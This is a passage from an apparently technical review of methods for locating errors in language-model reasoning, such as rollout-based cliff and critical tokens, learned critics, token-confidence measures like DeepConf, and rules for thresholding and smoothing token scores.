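Ko and colleagues also used cliffs to train models, with a version of direct preference optimisation that they call Cliff-DPO. They found cliffs in solutions to the GSM8K training problems and ran 64 rollouts for each of the ten most likely tokens at those positions. Training then made the tokens that avoided the drop more likely and the cliff token less likely, with the loss applied only at the cliff.

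The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems after training on each type of cliff.

| Model | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5 | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.8 |

Uncertain and sampled-off cliffs gave larger gains than deterministic ones. They also supplied more training examples, so Ko and colleagues repeated the test with an equal number of examples from each type. The differences shrank. For Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, the order reversed, with 41.5% for deterministic cliffs, 40.7% for uncertain ones and 40.2% for sampled-off ones.

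Training on deterministic cliffs improved both smaller models by about two points, although these cliffs are almost certainly not real drops. Some of Cliff-DPO's benefit may therefore come from something other than avoiding the tokens that cause failure. The results are evidence that cliffs contain useful training information, but only weak evidence that each cliff marks where a solution went wrong.

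### Earlier versions: pivotal and critical tokens

Microsoft had already used drops in success probability to train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) defines a pivotal token as one that sharply raises or lowers the success probability. Its main example is a GPT-4o solution with 529 rollouts per token, where the threshold for a pivotal token is a change of 0.2.

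Pivotal Token Search, the method Microsoft used to find these tokens, compares the success probability at the start and end of a solution. If the difference is large enough, it splits the solution and compares the ends of each part, continuing until it reaches single tokens. This takes less computing than running rollouts at every position, but the search can miss a drop if a later rise within the same part cancels it out.

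Rises and falls in the chance of success often seem to cancel out within a few tokens. When Ko and colleagues compared success probabilities only every four tokens, they found just 41% of their cliffs, and 40% of the blocks they flagged contained no cliff. They attribute this to real rises and falls within a block, but noise would have the same effect. Each estimate uses fresh rollouts, so an estimate that is low by chance at one token is usually followed by a higher one at the next.

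In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) ran 64 rollouts after each token of a wrong solution to find the point at which the solution is lost. The critical token is the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the solution. When they made the model choose a different token at that point, about 30% of continuations were correct, and more than 90% of solutions had at least one correct continuation in 64 attempts.

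A critical token can come well after the solution starts to fail. If the success probability drops from 0.60 to 0.04 at one token and from 0.04 to 0 at a later one, the later token is critical, but the earlier one accounts for most of the drop. In a comparison by Ko and colleagues, resampling from before the first cliff worked better than resampling from before the critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, it corrected 43% of continuations of wrong solutions, compared with 12% for resampling from before the critical token.

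### The drop and the false statement can be in different places

Lin and colleagues compared critical tokens with the tokens that human annotators marked as errors. They used 200 wrong solutions written by Llama-3-8B, 100 from each of two data sets.

| Position of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| On the marked error | 35 | 13 |
| Before the marked error | 33 | 56 |
| After the marked error | 32 | 31 |

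Even for calculation errors, where the match should be closest, the critical token did not coincide with the error in 57% of the GSM8K cases and 80% of the MATH cases. Part of the mismatch comes from the definition. A model that writes "20 − 12 = 6" may still recheck the subtraction, so a few rollouts can succeed until it writes "She keeps 3". The critical token would then come after the error. Exact matching also counts a critical token only one or two tokens from the error as a miss, and the comparison does not show how many misses were that close.

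Some critical tokens come before the error. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the critical token is "owed". No continuation from it reached the correct answer, but replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. A word like this can commit a model to the wrong reading of a problem before it does any calculation.

The chance of success can drop even when the model makes a valid choice. In an example from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, a model solving an equation with fractions can either multiply both sides by each denominator separately or cross-multiply directly. Both methods are correct, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. A flag at the start of the other method would mark a weakness of the model rather than an error in the text.

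Cliff tokens have the same problem, as Ko and colleagues show with Qwen3-4B's solution to the first problem of the 2025 AIME. The success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. Both drops were well above their thresholds. The solution also contained a miscalculated value, 443, but not at either cliff. After the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, the success probability rose to 0.80, and the final answer was right.

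Both cliff tokens made failure more likely, but neither was the wrong number, so a reader who checked only those tokens would have missed the error. A drop in the chance of success shows where the model became likely to fail, which is useful for deciding where to restart a solution. To find the error, the reader still has to examine the text on both sides of the drop.

### Why some wrong solutions show no drop

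A probability can't fall far if it is already close to zero. If a model starts with a 3% chance of solving a problem, even an obviously false statement in its solution can lower that chance by at most 0.03, well below the smallest threshold of 0.18.

Ko and colleagues found no cliffs in Llama-3.2-1B's solutions to the AIME. All 30 solutions were wrong, and the success probability stayed below 0.05 throughout. Across all three benchmarks, 52.5% of this model's wrong solutions never reached a success probability of 0.18. Llama-3.1-8B, which solves less than 1% of AIME problems, also had no cliffs in its wrong AIME solutions.

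An error on an easy problem can also leave the chance of success almost unchanged, because the model can correct it. If a strong model nearly always notices that "20 − 12 = 6" is wrong, most rollouts after the 6 will still succeed. For Phi-4, Microsoft searched for pivotal tokens only in problems that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because these tokens are rare outside that range.

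A solution with no sudden drops may be correct, but it may also contain errors that the model would correct, or the model may never have had a realistic chance of solving the problem. The last case is especially awkward because readers most need help with the problems a model can't solve.

### The cost of rollouts, and a cheaper estimate

Finding the cliffs in 1,610 solutions took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs. The average was about 2.5 hours per solution, ranging from roughly half an hour for GSM1K to 7.5 hours for the AIME. The number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the solution's length, because a longer solution has more starting points and longer rollouts. With 64 rollouts per token, a solution of *T* tokens requires generating about 32*T*² tokens, which is 2.9 million for a 300-token solution and 288 million for a 3,000-token one.

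The method also requires the correct answer to determine which rollouts succeed, so it is more useful for research and for producing training data than for checking an answer that nobody has verified.

Lin and colleagues replaced rollouts with two language models, one trained on right solutions and one on wrong solutions. A token is likely to be critical if the first model considers it improbable and the second considers it probable. With their settings, the score is proportional to

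*P*_right² / *P*_wrong

where a low score marks a suspect token. If the models give "6" probabilities of 0.05 and 0.40, this ratio is 0.006. If they give "8" probabilities of 0.85 and 0.50, it is 1.4. Like an implicit reward, the score depends on how two models' probabilities for the same token differ.

Lin and colleagues estimate that this takes 0.002% of the computation needed for rollouts on GSM8K, not counting the sampling of solutions used to train the two models. They used the scores to weight tokens during preference training, which raised average accuracy on GSM8K to 77.2%, versus 75.4% for the best alternative they tested. The gain shows that the scores help with training, but not that they match either the critical tokens or the human-marked errors.

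### Drops in a reward learned from demonstrations

A single trained model can also score every token of a new solution, without rollouts or a known answer. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained such a model on experts' worked solutions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of specifying it in advance.

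Their scoring model, the critic, learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. The good set contains the expert solutions and any model-written solutions with the same final answer. The bad set contains model-written solutions with a different answer and expert solutions that the researchers deliberately corrupted. Including model-written text in both sets makes it harder for the critic to succeed by recognising the expert's style. The language model trains alongside the critic to earn a higher reward, so the critic keeps training on new solutions.

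For each token, the critic estimates the probability *D* that the solution so far belongs to the good set. The reward is ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)). If *D* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at one token, the reward falls from 2.20 to −0.85.

To test whether these falls locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues started with correct GSM8K solutions and planted one error in each, by swapping an operator or changing a number. They took the largest one-token fall as the predicted location. Hit@1 is the share of predictions within one token of the planted error, and Hit@7 is the share within seven. (In other research, Hit@7 often means that the right answer is among the top seven guesses, but here there is only one guess.)

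The table gives hit rates in per cent, with the rate expected by chance in brackets. The last column is for critics that give one score to each block of 15 tokens.

| Critic built on | Every token, Hit@1 | Every token, Hit@7 | Blocks of 15, Hit@7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

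The best evidence is in the first column, where the Llama critic was within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with 12.1% by chance. The highest number, 86.1%, is less impressive because guessing would achieve 56.0%. Grade-school solutions are short, so a window of 15 tokens covers much of the text.

These results are for an easy version of the task. Every test solution contained exactly one error, so the critic never had to detect whether there was one. The errors were sudden changes to otherwise correct text, and the critic's training data included corrupted solutions.

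For errors that models make on their own, Fanconi and colleagues give only examples. In one, the reward falls sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is correct, since 12 − 8 is 4, so the mistake must be using this calculation for the problem. The critic's reaction to this kind of error is encouraging, but we can't tell from one example how often it would react.

### Conditional reward modelling

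A success probability estimated from rollouts can fall and rise many times, so several drops may be candidates for the error. Conditional reward modelling, introduced in *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), uses a score that can only fall. It scores steps instead of tokens. (This is not the Zhang group whose PRMs appear in earlier sections.)

For each step *t*, the model estimates *h*(*t*), the chance that this step takes the solution into a "wrong state", given that no earlier step has done so. They define a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, which makes it similar to the state after a critical token. The chance that the solution is still sound after step *t* is

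*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

If we treat one minus each PRM score in the pens response as *h*, *S* falls from 0.98 to 0.15 at step 2. This drop of 0.83 equals the first-error probability for step 2 in the section on training. The size of a drop in *S* is therefore the estimated chance that the solution first went wrong at that step.

Training raises the final value of *S* for solutions with the right answer. For solutions with a wrong answer, it lowers the final *S* and raises the probability that the first error is at the labelled step. The labels come from the Math-Shepherd data, so the labelled step is the first one from which no rollout succeeded, which can be later than the false statement.

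Training with these location labels made the model much better at choosing correct answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues had it choose among 128 answers to each MATH-500 problem. Its choice was correct 38.2% of the time without the labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them. An ordinary PRM trained on the same data scored 54.6%.

Because *S* can't rise, it can't show a recovery. If step 3 were "Wait, 20 − 12 is 8", *S* would stay at 0.15 or below, even if the rest of the solution were correct. Gan and colleagues' repair probability addresses this case. Training also treats every solution with the right answer as free of wrong states, so an error that the solution later corrects should ideally cause no drop in *S*.

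Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested the method mainly by using it to choose among answers, guide a search and train language models. As evidence that it locates errors, they show two solutions in which the score drops at the first step labelled wrong and then stays low. A test of first-error accuracy, such as ProcessBench, would measure how often this happens.

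## Does low confidence in the writing model mark its errors?

Some of a model's errors coincide with low confidence, but so does a lot of correct text, and models also make mistakes with near certainty. Uncertainty is still easy to measure, because a language model already computes probabilities for every token it writes. Measuring it takes almost no extra compute and requires no trained PRM, rollouts or correct answer.

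### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability *p* of the token the model chose. Researchers often convert it to surprisal, −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* = 1 and grows as the token becomes less likely. The second measure is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens.

The third, token confidence, comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. (This is not the Fu group that developed TLDR.) It averages the logarithms of the *k* most likely tokens and reverses the sign:

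*C* = −(1/*k*) Σ ln *pⱼ*

*C* is high when the model is confident. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities, and their large negative logarithms raise *C*.

Suppose a model writes the wrong "6" after "20 − 12 =", and only three tokens are possible. In the first case below, the model gives "8" a probability of 0.70, "6" 0.20 and the third token 0.10, as in the first section. In the second case, it gives "6" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each. All logarithms are natural.

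| Measure | Unsure, writes "6" | Sure, writes "6" |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of "6" | 1.61 | 0.02 |
| Entropy | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Token confidence (*k* = 3) | 1.42 | 3.08 |

Entropy and token confidence depend only on the list of probabilities, so in the first case they would be the same if the model had written "8". They can show where an error was likely, but not whether the model made one. Surprisal would be only 0.36 for "8". In the second case, none of the three measures gives any warning.

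### DeepConf: the least confident stretch of a solution

Fu, Wang and colleagues designed DeepConf to improve majority voting, in which a model writes many solutions to a problem and the most common answer wins. DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually 2,048 tokens long, and scores each solution by its lowest window, because an average over the whole solution could hide a short breakdown in the reasoning. Other versions average the lowest 10% of windows or use only the last 2,048 tokens.

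The method then drops the solutions with the lowest scores and weights the remaining votes by confidence. It can also save computation by stopping solutions early. For each problem, the model first completes 16 solutions to set a confidence threshold, then abandons any later solution if the confidence in its window falls below that threshold.

With DeepSeek-8B, ranking solutions by the confidence of their lowest-confidence window and keeping the top 10% raised accuracy on four mathematics competitions by an average of 5.3 points over the best majority vote. Keeping 90% raised it by only 0.3 points. Results for other models were mixed. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the version that uses the last 2,048 tokens, with 512 solutions per problem. HMMT is another American mathematics competition.

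| Model and test | Majority vote | Top 10% by confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 97.0% to 99.9% is about one problem. Accuracy fell in the last row because the model was confident in some wrong solutions, which Fu, Wang and colleagues name as a key limitation. Early stopping reduced token use more consistently. With it, GPT-OSS-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens on the AIME with no loss of accuracy.

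The gains may also depend on having many solutions to choose from. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 128 solutions per question and found that DeepConf-style scores barely changed the majority vote, except when only the top 10% (about 13 solutions) could vote. In the original tests, the top 10% was 51 solutions.

All of these tests measure the accuracy of the final answer, and none checks whether the window with the lowest confidence contains the error. Even if it did, a window of 2,048 tokens would be a poor guide to the error's location, because it covers several pages of text, many times the length of the pens response.

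### Does DeepConf mostly measure length?

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) examined DeepConf's score with signal-processing tools. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 problems, 200 from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K.

Mallappa used AUROC to compare correct and wrong solutions to the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems would not affect the result. Mallappa excluded solutions that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer. After that exclusion, only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and wrong solutions.

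| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring shorter solutions worked better than DeepConf on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. For the last row, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the confidence score from the logarithm of the length, then subtracted that prediction from the score, and the remainder was no better than guessing.

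The score varies with length partly because a longer solution has more windows, and the minimum of more values tends to be lower. For example, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the lowest of three rolls averages about 2.0.

Averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove this effect, because confidence drifts slowly, with high and low stretches that last for hundreds or thousands of tokens. The average keeps these drifts, and a longer solution has more time to reach a new low. If the tokens' confidence values were independent, averaging would shrink the random variation by a factor of √2,048, or about 45, so all windows would have nearly the same average and the effect would almost disappear.

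Mallappa tested this explanation within individual solutions, so differences between good and bad solutions can't account for the result. As the examined part of a solution grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the confidence of its lowest window fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K. Shuffling the tokens, which keeps the same values but removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. For artificial signals with the same pattern of slow and fast changes but random timing, the falls were 1.10 and 0.75. Drift alone can therefore explain the fall.

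This is also a problem for locating errors, because every solution, even one without mistakes, has a window where confidence is lowest. In a long solution, confidence may have drifted down there by chance.

Shorter windows helped somewhat on MATH500 but not on GSM8K. On MATH500, a running average that mainly covers the last 256 tokens reached an AUROC of 0.684, still below the AUROC for length. Mallappa also found that token-to-token fluctuation was slightly more rapid in wrong solutions. Length did not explain this difference, but the difference was too small to improve the vote. DeepConf's early stopping did not help either. With half the full compute on MATH500, generating fewer solutions gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

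The audit covers only one 1.5-billion-parameter model and two sets of fairly easy problems. DeepConf's largest gains came from bigger models on harder problems, and Mallappa does not claim that the method fails there. The figure of 0.486 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.372 to 0.607. Adjusting for length may also remove useful information. If a model loses confidence and writes more when it has difficulty, the adjustment discards the part of the confidence signal that overlaps with length. Still, anyone who uses such a score should check that it does better than length alone.

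### Lowest Span Confidence: the least confident pair of words

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look at much shorter stretches. Their method averages the token probabilities within each word and then averages each word with its neighbour. The pair with the lowest average determines the risk score:

risk = −ln min[(*qₖ* + *qₖ*₊₁)/2]

Here *qₖ* is the average token probability of word *k*. Using pairs prevents one unusual word from dominating the score. If a correct but rare surname has a probability of 0.01 and its neighbours have 0.90, the lowest pair averages 0.455 and the risk is 0.79. If two neighbouring words both have a probability of 0.01, the risk is 4.61.

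In one RAGTruth response, a model wrote that France had opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. According to the source material, India had opposed American involvement. The method picked out the words "opposed Indian" and gave the response a risk score at the 99.9th percentile of its group. Perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal of the whole response, put it at the 39.5th percentile.

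For short answers to factual questions, the method separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the probability of the least likely token. On the longer responses in RAGTruth, the method scored 0.59 and the probability of the least likely token scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Qiao and colleagues also tested whether low confidence shows where an error is, which Fu, Wang and colleagues did not. For the 411 faulty responses among 899 from RAGTruth, Qiao's group checked how often the place with the lowest confidence overlapped a span that people had marked as faulty.

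| Least confident | Overlap with a marked span (%) | Overlap in the lowest three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| Word | 4.7 | 26.1 |
| Pair of tokens | 14.8 | 37.7 |
| Pair of words | 14.3 | 35.5 |

The pair of words missed the marked text in about six out of seven faulty responses, and much of the 14.3% hit rate may be due to chance. If about 5% of the tokens in these 899 responses were marked, as in RAGTruth as a whole, and the faulty responses were of average length, about 11% of the tokens in the faulty ones would be marked, and a random pair of words would do nearly as well.

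Choosing the least likely token was far worse at locating errors than choosing a token at random, probably because models have many ways to phrase ordinary text. In one faulty response, people had marked unsupported instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs, but the model was least confident in the pair "Based on", a correct stock phrase.

Length affects this score as well. At a threshold that caught 80% of the wrong answers to factual questions, the method also flagged 30% of the shortest quarter of correct answers and 71% of the longest quarter.

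### TRACE: a peak combined with two averages

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, combine local and global measures into one risk score:

*R* = α*D* + β*M* + γ*L*

*D* is a summary of entropy that weights tokens by position. *M* is the highest entropy in any short window, which preserves a brief peak that an average would dilute. *L* is the total surprisal of the answer divided by *T*^ρ, where *T* is the number of tokens, so it equals the total when ρ is 0 and the average when ρ is 1. For a nine-token answer with a total surprisal of 6, a ρ of 0.5 gives 6/3 = 2, which is between the total and the average of 0.67.

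On four sets of questions, including word problems and general knowledge, TRACE separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.772. The best of 19 existing measures, the total log probability of the answer, scored 0.758. TRACE+, a second version that learns from labelled answers how to weight a larger set of features, reached 0.792.

The local measures contributed little to that result. TRACE+ scored 0.786 without local entropy and 0.757 without answer length, the feature whose removal lowered the score most. Xu and colleagues checked whether TRACE+ was just measuring length, and it remained the best method within groups of short, medium and long answers.

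Xu and colleagues also tested TRACE+ on "localised" errors, where an answer is wrong because of one number, name or claim. They compared these answers with correct ones of similar length. TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names and similar details, and 0.607 for false claims. But the test scores whole answers, so it does not measure localisation. Xu and colleagues caution that a peak in uncertainty is not a direct label for a faulty token.

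### Why confidence falls in correct text

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Alternatively" when they reconsider something. In Mallappa's audit, confidence at such words fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the solution's average on MATH500 and 1.0 on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and wrong solutions. Wrong solutions contained somewhat more of these words (on MATH500, 6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 in correct solutions), but a single dip is very weak evidence that a solution is wrong.

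*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in a 32-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek family. The model's average probability of starting a new paragraph with "Wait" was 25.8% in wrong solutions and 15.4% in correct ones. If wrong and correct solutions had equal numbers of paragraphs, about 63% of the paragraphs starting with "Wait" would come from wrong solutions, which is only moderately better than the 50% expected by chance.

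The role of a "Wait" also depends on where it appears. Hwang and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct answer through each solution and found that it often jumped. A "Wait" before the jump usually began a change of approach, while one after it usually began a check of an answer the model had already reached. The word itself is not a mistake in either case. Any error is more likely to be in the text the model is reconsidering, so a flag on "Wait" would come too late.

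Confidence also drops when several wordings would work equally well. Before step 2 of the pens response, a model might give "20", "Her", "The" and "Change" a probability of 0.25 each. All four are good ways to begin, but the entropy is 1.39, higher than the 0.80 at the uncertain "6" in the earlier example. A detector that flags the highest entropy would flag the harmless opening word and miss the wrong number. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Momentum for Reasoning* that using entropy to select important tokens also selects punctuation and surface phrasing.

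### Errors the model is sure of

Training can make wrong reasoning look more certain. Chen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. They tracked entropy at "critical" tokens, whose entropy was unusually high for their response and whose probability changed substantially with training. These make up about 5% to 10% of tokens.

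Average entropy at the critical tokens started at about 1.6 and fell during training. It fell faster in wrong solutions and ended lower than in correct ones, which Chen and colleagues call "hallucinated certainty". A detector that looks for low confidence at these tokens would, on average, rank the wrong solutions as safer. Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions only by their final answers, so the result does not show that the critical tokens were themselves errors.

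The word-pair method also fails on confident errors. Qiao and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the sound RAGTruth responses. Flagging responses at random at that rate would also catch 10% of the faulty ones. The method caught 14.7% of the ordinary faulty responses but only 9.4% of those that the model had written with high average confidence, which is no better than chance.

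As the previous section showed, rollouts also tend to miss errors that the model was almost certain to make.

### Does a model's stated confidence drop at the first error?

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four models give one percentage after each step for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. The models wrote 15,200 solutions to GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. Theron then focused on problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

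Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first error in each solution without seeing the stated percentages. The main analysis uses the 2,017 solutions in which it located an error. As a check, Claude also judged 200 solutions from ProcessBench. It found the exact step of the error in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and found no error in 97 of the 100 error-free ones.

The table uses the second percentage, the model's confidence in the solution so far. The middle columns show how often this confidence dropped by at least 10 points at the first error and at sound steps in the same position.

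| Model | Confidence at the first error (%) | Drop at the error (%) | Drop at a sound step (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| Phi-4 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.500 |

Only Llama's confidence fell noticeably more often at errors than at other steps, and even then it didn't fall at more than 90% of the errors. The AUROC compares steps in the same position because later steps are more likely to follow an error. Otherwise, the step number alone would give an AUROC of about 0.7, much higher than that of any model's stated confidence.

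Theron then replaced the percentages at the first error with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. All four models reached more correct final answers with the low figure. The share of correct answers rose from 10.6% to 20.8% for Llama and from 2.0% to 24.5% for Phi-4. These models could sometimes repair an error when a low percentage was inserted, although they rarely produced one themselves.

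False alarms were costly. When Theron put the low figure on a sound step, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 81.8% to 68.8%. We can work out how accurate a flag must be before this kind of intervention helps:

minimum precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on faulty steps + loss on sound steps)

For Llama, this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or about 56%. For Qwen, which lost only 3.5 points on sound steps, it is about 36%.

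The models in this experiment have 7 to 15 billion parameters, and none is a newer reasoning model that routinely checks its own work. Theron also required them to state their confidence in a fixed format while solving the problem. A model might do better if it reviewed the solution afterwards.

### Error signals inside the model

A token's probability is limited as an error signal because the model computes it before writing the token. At later tokens, the model can take the completed answer into account. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for an error signal in the model's internal activations at the line break right after an answer.

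Kumaran and colleagues gave 7,227 general-knowledge questions to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, then showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers tried to predict which wrong answers it would reject.

| Predictor | AUROC, wrong answers only |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the answer | 0.481 |
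| Best combination of outward signals, including stated confidence | 0.715 |
| Activations at the line break | 0.958 |

The activations were informative even though the model computes them before it reads the request to check the answer. They also seem to contribute to the check. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer, restoring the activations at the line break restored the model's ability to detect errors. The main findings held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for a second task.

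The 0.958 measures how well the activations predict the model's own verdict on a set of answers that were all wrong, not how well they separate wrong answers from right ones. Errors that the model would accept can still go undetected. Token probabilities did help predict whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.74 for stated confidence.

Each answer in this experiment was short and received a single verdict, so the experiment did not test whether activations can be used to locate an error within a longer text. The closest evidence comes from the probe by Obeso and colleagues, which picked out invented details in long answers better than entropy did but had to be trained on labelled details.

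## How should token and step scores be combined?

Readers usually want a highlighted span or one verdict on the whole response, so token or step scores must be converted into one of these. A span requires a threshold and rules about neighbouring tokens, and a verdict requires an aggregation rule, such as taking the minimum or product of the scores. A poor choice in either case can hide an error that the detector found or flag one that isn't there.

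### How many false flags does a threshold allow?

A threshold on token scores has to be very strict, because a response contains so many tokens. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of sound tokens, each independently of the others. The chance that a clean 300-token answer gets at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95

To bring the share of clean answers with a false flag down to 5%, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one correct token in 5,800. Scoring steps instead of tokens reduces the problem. If an answer had ten steps, a 1% false-flag rate per step would put a false flag on about 10% of clean answers.

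False flags are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If they came in runs of ten, a 1% rate would mean 0.3 runs per answer on average, and only about 26% of clean answers would have at least one.

Requiring two flagged tokens in a row, as Qwen3Guard does, also reduces false alarms. If each token in a clean 300-token answer had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, only about 3% of such answers would contain two flagged tokens in a row. But the rule misses one-token errors, which make up 10.5% of the marked spans in RAGTruth, according to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*. These errors may be more common in mathematics, where one wrong digit can be the whole error.

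A developer can also set the threshold without assuming independence, by taking the highest token score in each of many clean answers and choosing a threshold that only 5% of these maxima exceed. This threshold should then falsely flag about 5% of new clean answers, as long as they resemble the old ones in length and subject.

The same problem arises when a system checks an agent's score after every action and raises an alarm at the first low one. *E-valuator* (2025) compared ways to limit these false alarms. A fixed threshold on the raw scores kept the false alarm rate below the target on medical questions but not always on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Recalibrating the scores did not solve the problem, because even a score that is accurate at each step gets many chances to cross the threshold. A sequential test, which limits the chance of any false alarm over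 the whole run, kept the rate below every target on all the data sets.

### Smoothing scores and joining tokens

Smoothing adjusts each token's score based on its neighbours. A moving average replaces the score with the mean score in a short window of tokens. *CORTEX* instead uses label-persistence smoothing, which assumes that faulty tokens usually follow faulty tokens and sound tokens usually follow sound ones. The smoothed score is the probability that the token is faulty, summed over all possible sequences of labels.

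The table compares the two methods on the middle token of three. The version of label persistence used here is simplified. It treats the scores as probabilities, gives each label a 0.9 chance of carrying over to the next token, and starts with both labels equally likely.

| Error scores of three tokens | Middle token, moving average | Middle token, label persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
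| 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.10, 0.99, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

Both methods fill the gap in the first row. In the second row, both push an isolated score of 0.90 below a threshold of 0.5. That is useful if the score was a false alarm, but it would also remove the flag from a wrong "6" among correct tokens. In the last row, the isolated score is high enough to stay above the threshold after label-persistence smoothing. The moving average would put it below the threshold whatever its value, because even a score of 1 between two scores of 0.10 averages only 0.40.

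Token scores can also be combined within a word, since one word can contain several tokens. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) flags a word only if all its tokens look faulty. This removes stray flags, but if "2002" is split into "20" and "02" and only "02" looks wrong, the year gets no flag.

A detector can also join flagged tokens across a small gap. Suppose it flags tokens 41 to 43 and 45 to 47. If a person marked tokens 41 to 47 as one error, each short flag has an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43, and joining them raises it to 1. If the person marked two separate errors that match the two flags, joining lowers the IoU with each from 1 to 0.43. The best maximum gap therefore depends on how the annotators divided the text.

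*Ask a Local* (2025) scores every word, selects words with a threshold tuned on validation data, and has a language model predict where the false passage around each selected word starts and ends.

### How much do small boundary shifts matter?

A flag in nearly the right place can still fail a strict span measure. The table shows a marked span of five tokens, the median length in RAGTruth, and a flag of the same length that starts too early or too late.

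| Shift of the flag | Shared tokens | Token F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One token | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Two tokens | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

If the flag shifts by one token, it fails both an exact-match rule and a minimum IoU of 0.75, even though 298 tokens in a 300-token answer would still have the right label.

A model can score much higher on tokens than on spans, as results from a different task show. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) look for AI-written passages in texts that people and language models wrote together. Their best model had a token F1 of 0.98, but it matched only 45.7% of the passages at a minimum IoU of 0.3 and 37.2% at 0.9.

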